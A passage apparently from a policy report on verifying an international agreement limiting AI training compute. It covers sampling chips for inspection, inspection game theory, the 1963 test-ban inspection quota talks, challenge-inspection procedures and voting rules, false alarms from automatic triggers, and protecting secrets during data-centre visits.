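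Because chips come eight to a server, a state that wanted to remove 1,000 chips could do so by emptying 125 servers. Inspectors would then be looking for 125 servers among 12,500, and by the formula they would have to open 296 for a 95% chance of finding one. In the visit described earlier, inspectors opened 300 servers and read 2,400 serial numbers, but against this kind of removal those count as only 300 checks, barely more than the number required. If the state had instead taken one chip from each of 1,000 servers, the same sample would almost certainly have exposed it. The IAEA also plans for the worst case. Bevill and colleagues describe how its experts calculate the chance of detection for a range of thefts, from a lot of material out of a few items to a little out of many, and report the lowest. If the state emptied only 13 servers, inspectors would have to open about 2,570 for the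 same 95% chance, which would take one team about 430 hours at ten minutes each.

Inspectors may also look at a fake chip without recognising it. If they recognise only half of the fakes they see, they need about twice as many checks. The IAEA deals with this by using up to three measurement methods and reserving the most accurate for a few items. In the enrichment example, inspectors measure 25 cylinders of enriched uranium with a method that has a 15% error, 12 with one that has a 2% error, and seven with one that has a 0.1% error. A data-centre team could similarly read the serial numbers in 300 servers, run a test job on 30 of them, and send a few chips to a laboratory.

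Once a site has monitoring devices, inspectors could sample those instead of the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. This is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also save a lot of work. Suppose each of the site's 3,125 racks has a sensor. To hide a forbidden run of 100 days, the operator has to falsify the readings for about 29,000 chips, or 900 racks. Inspectors who examine 11 racks at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 900. If the operator spreads the run over a year, it needs only about 250 racks, and the inspectors need to examine 38. This works only if tampering leaves marks that the inspectors can see, which it would not do if a design flaw let the operator alter readings remotely.

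### Why visits should be unpredictable

Inspectors need to be unpredictable about when they inspect as well as which chips they check. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for RAND, Melvin Dresher used game theory to study an inspector with a fixed number of inspections and an opponent who may try to cheat between them. The inspector might check items from an assembly line under a limit on weapons production, or ground tremors under a ban on nuclear tests.

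The simplest useful case has two periods and one inspection. The state can violate the agreement once, in either period, or comply throughout. It gets +1 for an uncaught violation, −1 for a caught one, and 0 for compliance. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse. After the first period, the state knows whether the inspector has used the inspection.

If the state waits and the visit comes in the first period, it can violate safely in the second and get +1. If the state waits and the visit does not come, it knows that the inspector will come in the second period, so it complies and gets 0. The state's payoffs are therefore:

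| | State violates in period 1 | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector visits in period 2 | +1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the inspector visits first. A state that violates at once gets −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p on average, and a state that waits gets p. The inspector wants to make the better of these two options as poor as possible, which happens when they are equal:

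1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

The inspector should therefore visit in the first period with probability 1/3. The state can then expect a payoff of 1/3 at best. Its best strategy is to violate at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait. If both sides play this way, the state cheats successfully four times in nine, gets caught once in nine, and complies four times in nine.

An inspector who always came in the same period would do much worse, because the state would violate in the other one and get +1. Choosing the period by coin toss is also a mistake. The state could then wait and get 1/2 on average, because half the time the inspector would have already used the only visit. It is better to save the visit for the second period more than half the time, so that the threat of inspection more often lasts until then.

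In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis give a formula, which they credit to Michael Maschler, for any number of periods and visits. Monthly periods roughly fit the 100,000-chip site because a forbidden run there takes 29 days. Over 12 monthly periods with the same payoffs, the formula gives the game a value to the state of 0.85 with one visit a year, 0.55 with three, 0.18 with six, and 0.01 with nine. Nine visits on well-chosen random dates are therefore nearly as good as twelve.

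Heavier penalties can replace some visits. In the two-period game, raising the penalty for getting caught from 1 to 10 lowers the value to the state from 1/3 to 1/12. With a single visit, no penalty lowers it to zero, because there is always some chance that the inspector comes in the first period and leaves the second free.

Later work makes the model more practical. Maschler assumed that the inspector could announce the odds in advance. An inspectorate could likewise publish how it draws its inspection dates while keeping each draw secret. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a version by Bernhard von Stengel in which the state may violate several times and the game ends when the inspector first catches it. The inspector's best strategy in this version does not depend on how many violations the state intends, which helps because the inspector would not know that number.

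In Dresher's game, a visit always catches a violation in progress, but real data-centre inspectors cannot see what chips are computing. The game also assumes that a past violation leaves no trace, but meter readings and repair logs might reveal one months later. The basic game has no false alarms either. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) brings the model closer to ordinary statistical testing, where an inspector can wrongly accuse an innocent party. The payoffs are the hardest part to fill in, because nobody can measure what a secret AI model would be worth to a government. The results are more useful for comparing inspection schedules than for predicting whether a state will cheat.

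### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted challenge inspections, in which teams would visit the sites of suspicious tremors to look for radioactive debris. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* reports that the Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was proposing 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961.

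Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev returned to an offer of two or three inspections in December 1962. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately indicated two to four. President John F. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from an earlier range of 12 to 20. No interpreter had been present at Dean's conversations, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections.

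The Americans had technical grounds for asking for fewer inspections. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, explained them in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Better data had cut the estimated number of relevant Soviet tremors by a factor of 2.5, to about 170 a year. His staff then ruled out those that were clearly natural, for example because they were too deep, which left 30 to 40 that worried them most. The United States would keep the right to inspect any of the 170. Fisher thought this would deter cheating because "the fellow doesn't know which one you are going to pick".

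None of this produced a quota of exactly seven. In New York that January, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko asked for specific values linking the technical conditions to the quota. William Foster, who led the American side, doubted that an exact relationship existed and said that political judgements were also involved, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Fedorenko replied that the Americans had halved their earlier figure, which showed that it had never had any foundation.

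The sampling method used for chips gives a rough idea of how likely each number of inspections was to catch a secret test. Suppose 35 tremors in a year look equally suspicious, one is a secret test, and an inspection at the right place would always confirm it. Seven random inspections have a 20% chance of finding it, and three have a 9% chance. If five of the 35 are tests, the chance of finding at least one is 70% with seven inspections and 38% with three. Statistics can't determine which of these chances is good enough for a government, and an article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers of inspections as political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept.

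US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that inspections had to deter the Soviet Union, and that any testing that escaped detection had to be too limited to affect the military balance substantially. A low chance of catching each test may meet that standard if a country needs a series of tests to gain much, because the overall risk of getting caught grows with each one. An AI agreement may not have this advantage, because a single undeclared training run could give a state everything it wanted, so inspectors might get only one chance to catch it.

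Foster objected to three inspections partly because the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year, leaving only two for the other months. Dresher's inspector faces the same problem with a single visit. In April 1963 the Americans and British reportedly tried to get around the yearly limit. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report based on unnamed sources, described an offer of about 30 inspections spread over seven years, an average of just over four a year, which was close to the Soviet figure. The offer would also have made cheating late in the year riskier, because the Soviet Union could not have counted on inspections having run out for the year.

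Rusk thought the procedures mattered more than the number of inspections. He said even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the procedures were bad, and he wanted to settle who would choose the sites, how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the teams. But the number was easy to understand, and it had become a test of loyalty in American politics. Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, complained that people who wanted more than a certain number of inspections were considered good patriots and people who wanted fewer were considered "soft on communism".

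On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, so it didn't need inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement who started with a quota could likewise end up with a treaty that covers only what states can already see from outside. They would have a better chance of avoiding this if they first agreed on the smallest breach they needed to catch and the risk of missing it they could accept, and then used these to calculate the number of visits.

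## Challenge inspections of suspected sites

A state could train a forbidden model at a site it has never declared, where routine inspectors have no right to go. Someone first has to notice the site. A government or the inspectorate then has to request a challenge inspection, the request has to get past a vote, and inspectors have to reach the building while there is still something to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 set deadlines for these steps, many of them in hours. There is no public record of anyone using either procedure, so it is unclear whether inspectors could meet the deadlines in practice.

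### Finding a suspected site

Commercial satellites can find large data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, signs of a site of 50 to 100 megawatts or more include very large halls, often with pale flat roofs, clusters of cooling fans several feet across, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation. Analysts can see these in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

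Smaller sites, especially those in existing city buildings, may have none of these features, and in hot countries the substation may be indoors. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 50-megawatt site holds about 36,000 chips and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 81 days. Satellites would therefore have a fair chance of spotting a site that could complete the whole run in a few months, but little chance of spotting the 6-megawatt sites in Scher and Thiergart's example of a run split 20 ways.

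Searching a whole country this way would also be expensive. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $140 million, so analysts need some other clue about where to look.

Electricity records could provide grounds for a challenge inspection. A new customer that draws 50 megawatts day and night stands out in a grid operator's records. However, the records do not show what the customer does with the power, and the suspected country holds them. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in the records, but the turbines' exhaust stacks are visible from above.

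For finding hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to whistleblowers and other human sources. A report is much more likely when more people know about the site. Suppose 200 people know about an undeclared site and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. It falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 people know but close surveillance cuts each person's chance to 0.1%.

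*Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, Article X of a draft AI treaty, tries to make staff more likely to report violations. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The article would void any contract that stops staff from reporting violations, ban retaliation against them and their families, and require member states to offer them asylum and safe travel documents. Reports could be anonymous. These protections would help most in countries that people can leave, since an offer of asylum would be of little use to a technician at a closed military site who could not get out with her family.

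Governments' own intelligence would probably supply many of the leads, as it does for the IAEA, which receives voluntary tips from national agencies, according to Baker. Article X would require parties to use their national technical means to check each other's compliance, and would forbid them to interfere with those of other parties or deliberately hide things from them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for such promises in a database of 33 arms control treaties. They found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in two-party treaties, and concluded that protecting national technical means in a treaty with many members would be new. They seem to have overlooked the test-ban treaty, which is open to every state and also bars its parties from interfering with each other's national technical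 means.

### Making the request

Under the chemical convention, any party may request an inspection of any place on another party's territory or under its control. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the convention encourages governments to ask for an explanation first, and the accused state then has up to ten days to answer. A government can also skip this step and request an inspection at once. In ten days, the example site with 100,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the computation in a forbidden run. The test-ban treaty allows only 48 hours for an answer, which would suit AI better.

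The request goes to the convention's Executive Council, a committee of member states, and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW. It names the accused state, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, the rule that the state may have broken, and the information behind the suspicion. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the request does not have to name the site. The accused state must receive the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and the requesting government can withhold it until shortly before that deadline. This rule would be useful for AI too, since the accused state may have allies on the council who would warn it.

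The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) is stricter about evidence. It requires a request to be based on data from the treaty's own sensor network, on technical information that a government has lawfully gathered by national technical means, or on both, so a defector's account would not be enough. Negotiators could accept this rule because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive material, whereas a hidden training run does neither. The same rule in an AI agreement would shut out whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to say what a building is for. Article X requires only "credible information", which could include their accounts but leaves plenty of room to argue about what is credible.

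### Who can stop an inspection

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, preparations for an inspection stop unless at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote in favour within 96 hours of the request. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Inspections under Article X also need approval, by a majority of its own council.

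Suppose the example agreement has 20 members, all of them on its council, and one accuses another. Eight members, including the accuser, want the inspection. Five, including the accused, oppose it, and the other seven would rather not take sides.

| Rule, applied to 20 members | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | 15 against, to stop it | 4 against | The inspection goes ahead |
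| Test-ban treaty (same proportion) | 12 in favour | 7 in favour | No inspection |
| Draft Article X | 11 in favour | 8 in favour | No inspection |

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties bar both the accuser and the accused from voting, so each side has one fewer vote in those rows. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead even if all seven undecided members voted against it. Governments that depend on trade with both the United States and China would have good reasons to abstain, so a rule that counts abstentions as refusals would probably block many inspections of either country.

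If the United States and China were the only members, a council majority would require both votes, so the accused state could block any inspection. Under the test-ban treaty's rule, neither state could vote, so no inspection could be approved. Of the three rules, only the Chemical Weapons Convention's would work for an agreement that starts with two parties.

However, a rival could use the chemical rule to get inspectors into a building that holds valuable secrets. The convention deals with such abuse mostly after the inspection, when the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should pay some of the costs. That penalty would hardly discourage a government that wanted to look inside a leading AI laboratory. Managed access is better protection because it controls what inspectors see, letting the host conceal unrelated secrets.

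### From notice to entry

The host of a chemical weapons challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the point of entry. If the host objects to the requesting state's boundary around the site, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose another, which must include the whole of the original area. It must bring the inspectors to one of the two boundaries within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's boundary applies. The host must therefore let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival (36 + 72).

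Those 108 hours start when the team lands. Counting the notice, a host that uses every deadline has at least 120 hours, or five days, between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. The host has much less time at most declared facilities, where it must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours of landing and can spend at most three more hours on a briefing.

| | Shortest notice | Latest deadline | Other limits |
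|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | 12 hours before the team lands | Entry 108 hours after landing | 84 hours for the inspection, unless the host agrees to more |
| Test-ban treaty | 24 hours before the team lands | Landing six days after the request | 60 days, or 130 with an extension; 1,000 square kilometres |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours in general; two hours for some visits to declared facilities | Set by the notice | Access is selective |
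| Draft Article X | None given | Entry 24 hours after the call | 20 inspections a year per party |

The example site's 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second between them (100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15). In the 24 hours that Article X allows they could do

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 3.5% of a forbidden run. In 108 hours they could do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16%, and in 120 hours 1.7 × 10^25. A run that was 85% complete when the inspectors landed could therefore finish before they got in under the chemical deadlines, but not under Article X. A site with a million chips could start and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 69 hours, well within the chemical deadlines.

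The host could also use the time to remove the chips. If a truck carries 20 racks of 32 chips, clearing the large site would take about 156 truckloads, which would be hard to arrange in five days and harder to hide. The chips from a 5,000-chip site would fit in eight trucks. Inspectors might see from the remaining power lines and cooling pipes that someone had just emptied the building, but they could not tell what had been in it.

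The chemical convention addresses the removal of material from a site by monitoring the exits. Within 12 hours of the inspection team's landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves, and the inspectors take over when they reach the site's boundary. They can examine departing vehicles, subject to managed access. But the host doesn't have to start recording until at least 24 hours after it receives notice of the inspection, and the inspectors have no right to examine people leaving on foot or in private cars.

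These gaps may be tolerable for chemical weapons, which are bulky and leave traces, but they would be serious for AI because the most valuable thing at the site may be a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it elsewhere in about 27 minutes. Article X is stricter than the chemical convention on this point. It allows surveillance during the 24 hours before entry and lets officials inspect people as well as vehicles on the way out, but it has no rule about data connections. Cutting them would shut down services for a commercial site's customers, so it might be more realistic to require the site to preserve all logs from the moment of notice, with heavy penalties for missing logs.

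Article X also has a possible loophole, because both the inspected party and the party requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors. The new international body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent disputes when an inspection is requested if the lists are long enough. But if a state could remove names after learning of an inspection, it might not have to admit anyone within 24 hours.

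### What the inspectors could establish

Chemical weapons inspectors have up to 84 hours, and they start with the least intrusive methods. At an undeclared building, that would be plenty of time to open a few racks and settle the main question of whether it contains covered chips. A large team could even complete a full inventory. At ten minutes a server, 25 pairs of technicians on shift around the clock could open all 12,500 servers at a site with 100,000 chips in about 83 hours. Finding out what the chips had been computing would take longer and would depend on logs that the host might have altered.

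The test-ban treaty allows so much more time because its inspectors may not know exactly where to look. *On-site inspection*, published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty, explains that the sensors give only an approximate location, so a team may have to search 1,000 square kilometres. It adds that inspectors need to arrive quickly because aftershocks become rarer every day and some of the telltale radioactive elements decay quickly. In an AI inspection, the site would be small and its location known, but the evidence could disappear even faster, which argues for a short inspection that starts as soon as possible.

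Chemical weapons inspectors must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. Within 20 days of the end of the inspection, they send the host a draft of the final report so that the host can ask them to remove unrelated secrets. The final report contains the facts they found and an assessment of how well the host cooperated. It goes to the accuser, the host and every other party, and the council then considers whether the host broke the rules.

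An AI agreement would need a faster first report, because 20 days is enough time to complete about 70% of a forbidden run at the example site. If the inspectors found undeclared chips in use, they would need authority to report it the same day.

### How the IAEA gets in without a formal accusation

The IAEA has an older power to carry out special inspections when routine ones leave questions open. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led the agency's board to reconsider how to use that power. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the board ended up defining "special" to mean "rare". The agency carried out a little-noticed special inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

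Governments then gave the agency a lighter tool, the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. It is the template for the additional protocols mentioned earlier. States that sign an additional protocol have to report on all their nuclear fuel activities, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a place that the state has not declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. For certain visits to declared facilities, it needs to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The type of place determines what inspectors may do there.

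The protocol also makes a request for access less offensive to the state. Visits under it are called "complementary access", and a US regulation, *IAEA inspections*, lists them separately from special inspections. The agency may not check a state's wider declaration "mechanistically or systematically", as quoted in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*. It chooses some places to make sure they hold nothing undeclared, so a state can treat a request as routine. Baker finds that the IAEA investigates suspected sites much more often in states with the protocol, and attributes this to requests being less politically difficult.

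The protocol has weaknesses too. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, let officials offer the IAEA an adjacent location, or another way of answering its question, if they cannot provide access to the place it asked for. If a private owner refuses access, officials seek a warrant. Most data centres are also privately owned, so an AI agreement would need national laws that let officials get a warrant within hours. Inspecting an adjacent building would be less useful than it is for nuclear material, because chips leave no traces like the uranium that IAEA inspectors can look for in samples from the surroundings.

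### Why nobody has used the chemical procedure

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Common explanations are the political consequences of accusing another government, weak evidence, fear of retaliation, and the availability of other channels, though none of these fits every case.

The embarrassment of accusing another government cannot fully explain why governments avoid requesting challenge inspections, because some have made accusations without following them up. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its military base at Guantanamo Bay, and the United States left an allegation of its own untested. A formal request may still be harder to make than a public accusation, since the accuser has to produce its information and face whatever the inspectors find.

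On 14 April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian targets in response to a chemical attack in the town of Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. The coalition was sure enough of its evidence to launch missiles, so weak evidence does not explain why it didn't request an inspection. It may have thought it had nothing left to learn. It may also have found the procedure too slow, since a host that used every deadline could make it last about eight and a half days from the notice to the end of the inspection.

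Strong evidence can also be hard to use. A request must include the information behind the concern, and a government that learned of a secret site from an agent or an intercepted call might lose that source by explaining how it knew. This problem would be at least as bad for AI. If only 20 people know about a hidden cluster, a detailed request could help the suspected state work out which of them talked.

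Fear of retaliation is harder to test, because officials rarely admit to it. A state may worry that if it requests an inspection, the accused state will demand to inspect one of the accuser's sensitive sites, which the convention would allow. Cuba's complaint shows that even the United States could expect a counter-request. Two AI powers with secret military projects might both decide that it was safest never to request an inspection. However, states accepted years of mutual visits to missile bases, even though each inspection practically guaranteed one in return.

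The last explanation has the best support for attacks that have already happened. The OPCW can investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons through other procedures, and its investigators can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), a think tank in New York. A government that wants facts about an attack therefore has little need for a challenge inspection. These procedures do not help with suspected production or storage, where there has been no attack to investigate. An undeclared training run is more like secret production than like an attack. If negotiators included less confrontational procedures in an AI agreement, governments might use them for the easy cases and leave the hard ones unaddressed.

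Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, which Russia backed, fits this pattern. The patron cannot easily block the inspection itself, because it would need 31 votes on the council. It must use its influence in other ways, such as threatening the accuser or using a veto in the UN Security Council once the inspectors have reported. The article gives no count of cases with and without a patron, so it is hard to tell how much patrons matter. In an AI agreement, the main suspects would be great powers themselves, and smaller members would face stronger pressure to stay silent.

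### Whether an unused right deters cheating

The CTBTO considers deterrence a key benefit of its inspections, but it has an interest in thinking so, and nobody has been able to request one because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. Governments can request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none has. They may have complied with the convention because they feared an inspection, or they may have noticed that nobody requests one. Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will lose its credibility unless someone uses it.

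A rough calculation shows how likely an inspection request must be to deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 10 if it is caught. It then expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If an inspection would expose the violation nine times out of ten, the state must believe there is at least about a 10% chance that someone will request one.

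Suppose other governments had good grounds to request an inspection on ten earlier occasions and never did. If the chance of a request really were 10% each time, this would happen 35% of the time (0.9^10), so it would not prove the threat empty. After 30 such occasions without a request, the figure would be 4%, and a potential cheat could reasonably conclude that nobody would request an inspection. Nobody knows how many such occasions there have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but each one that passes without a request makes the threat less believable.

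Cheating may bring a larger gain in AI than this calculation assumes. If a secret model were worth 5 and the penalty for getting caught were still 10, the chance of a request would have to be at least 37% to deter cheating. A right that governments use once in a generation would not make a request that likely.

The IAEA's experience suggests that requests for challenge inspections should be routine. An AI agreement could give each party a few challenge inspections a year that it can use without stating a suspicion. States would then get used to receiving them, and inspectors would get practice before a crisis. Article X's limit of 20 inspections a year on each party's territory leaves room for this. New START allowed a similar number, 18 a year, although those inspections went to known bases. A limit reassures the host that inspections will not become harassment, but it also lets a cheat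 wait until the year's inspections have run out, a problem that occupied negotiators in 1963. Article X reduces this danger by letting a majority of the council change the limit.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering inspections automatically, so that verification would no longer depend on a government's willingness to accuse a powerful state. Their article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It describes a monitoring network that would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use, and data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the use of compute would trigger an inspection.

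They do not specify what would count as an anomaly or how often the system would be wrong. The error rate matters a great deal, because nearly all sites will be innocent. Suppose a country has 500 sites and two of them are breaking the rules. In a year, the system raises an alarm at 90% of the violators and, by mistake, at 5% of the innocent sites. The expected numbers are

real alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

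false alarms: 498 × 0.05 = 24.9

That makes about 27 alarms, of which about two are real. A site that sets off an alarm therefore has only a 7% chance of being in violation, even though the system sounds accurate. If the system checked every site once a month, with the same error rate and independent results, it would produce about 299 false alarms a year.

The 27 alarms would exceed Article X's limit of 20 inspections. If inspectors picked 20 of the 27 at random, they would reach an average of 1.35 of the two violators. They could do better by improving the system or by asking for a second kind of evidence before inspecting a site.

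| System | Alarms a year | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 26.7 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 6.8 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Two independent signals, each with 90% detection and 5% false alarms | 2.9 | 1.6 | 57% |

Requiring two signals cuts the alarms to about three, but each violator's chance of escaping rises from 10% to 19%. The signals also have to fail for different reasons. A heatwave would make a site's cooling equipment work harder and raise its power use, so a power meter and a thermal image could both raise false alarms on the same day. A power anomaly and a whistleblower's report make a better pair.

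A 5% false alarm rate could be optimistic. At the example site in the earlier section, raising the assumed power of a busy chip by only 7% determined whether there was enough unexplained energy for a forbidden run. Violators would also learn where the threshold was and try to stay below it, lowering the detection rate. Most of the data would come from sites and companies the authorities already know about. A hidden military cluster would not volunteer its data or sell cloud services, so the network might detect it only through the power grid or missing chips.

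False alarms have a political advantage. If 25 innocent sites are visited every year, a visit is no longer an accusation, and admitting inspectors is less embarrassing for the host. Governments would tolerate this many alarms only if most led to something less than a full inspection. The system could first ask the host to explain the anomaly within 48 hours, as the test-ban treaty does for clarifications between governments. Many hosts could answer with a maintenance record or a meter reading. If 80% of the innocent sites cleared themselves this way and none of the violators did, about seven alarms would remain, two of them real.

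Automatic triggers would still leave some politics in the process, since governments would have to agree on the thresholds and could quarrel over every revision. If the council also had to approve each inspection, undecided members could block it by abstaining, just as they could block a request from a government. The trigger would work better with the chemical convention's voting rule, under which an unexplained alarm would lead to an inspection unless three quarters of the council objected within 12 hours.

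## Giving inspectors access without giving away secrets

Inspectors who could open any server, read any log and enter any hall could verify almost everything in the example agreement. They could also learn how the host trains its models and which halls its military uses. Governments therefore limit what inspectors see, but each limit makes it easier for a cheating state to hide violations. Arms control experience shows how to balance access and secrecy for missiles and chemical plants, but the methods for checking a computation without exposing it are still proposals.

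### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the monitor notices it with probability τ, which rises as the first state opens up. S is the value that the agreement adds for the two sides together, all of which the monitor could offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state would gain from the new weapon, compared with getting caught. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the state complies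 if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.2, k = 1, S = 5 and G = 20, the left side is 1 + 4τ and the right side is 3, so τ must be at least 0.5. Suppose that above τ = 0.7, inspectors would learn so much that their government would prefer to attack or start an arms race. Any level of access between 0.5 and 0.7 would then support a deal. But if a secret AI model were worth 25 instead of 20, τ would have to be at least 0.75, and no level of access would support a deal.

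In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful beyond whether a state is complying. This result assumes that false alarms are rare. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, because honest states get punished too. Most alarms were false in the earlier example of automatic triggers, so an AI agreement could be hard to sustain even if its inspectors learned no secrets.

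Iraq in the 1990s shows how badly the trade-off between giving inspectors access and protecting secrets can go. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office both hid the weapons programmes and ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding without also learning how he was protected. US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the explanation that he was protecting his own security. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, though the recordings cannot confirm this.

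The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more hopeful case. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. American negotiators later proposed access to a single missile plant, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also decided that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

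### What a data-centre visit could reveal

How severe the trade-off is depends on what other secrets the site holds. A commercial data centre that only handles customers' requests would be fairly easy to open to inspectors. But as Daley points out in War on the Rocks, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The table lists what inspectors might learn at such a cluster.

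| Secret | How inspectors might learn it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | By copying files from a storage server | A rival state or company, which would get the model without paying to train it |
| Training methods | From job logs, software and the way cables link the chips | Rival developers, who could get more from their own chips |
| Military or intelligence work | From customer names, guarded halls and the timing of jobs | Foreign armed forces and intelligence agencies |
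| Total capacity | From chip counts and power supply | Governments estimating how much compute a rival could mobilise in a crisis |
| Bottlenecks | From repair records, idle chips and shortages of parts | Governments choosing export controls, or saboteurs choosing a target |
| Layout and security | From floor plans and the positions of guards and cameras | Anyone planning a theft, a cyberattack or a military strike |

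Inspectors do not need the model weights to count chips, so the host can protect the weights by banning personal devices and keeping visitors away from storage servers. But the chip count reveals the host's total compute, so a state that wants to keep that secret cannot join the example agreement, however discreet the inspectors are.

Governments may also want to hide weakness from inspectors. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government that boasts about its AI programme might likewise not want inspectors to see half-empty data centres.

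*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. This is easy to do for new sites, but it doesn't protect military work that runs on the same chips as commercial work. A state would have to move that military work to separate halls before inspections began.

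### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

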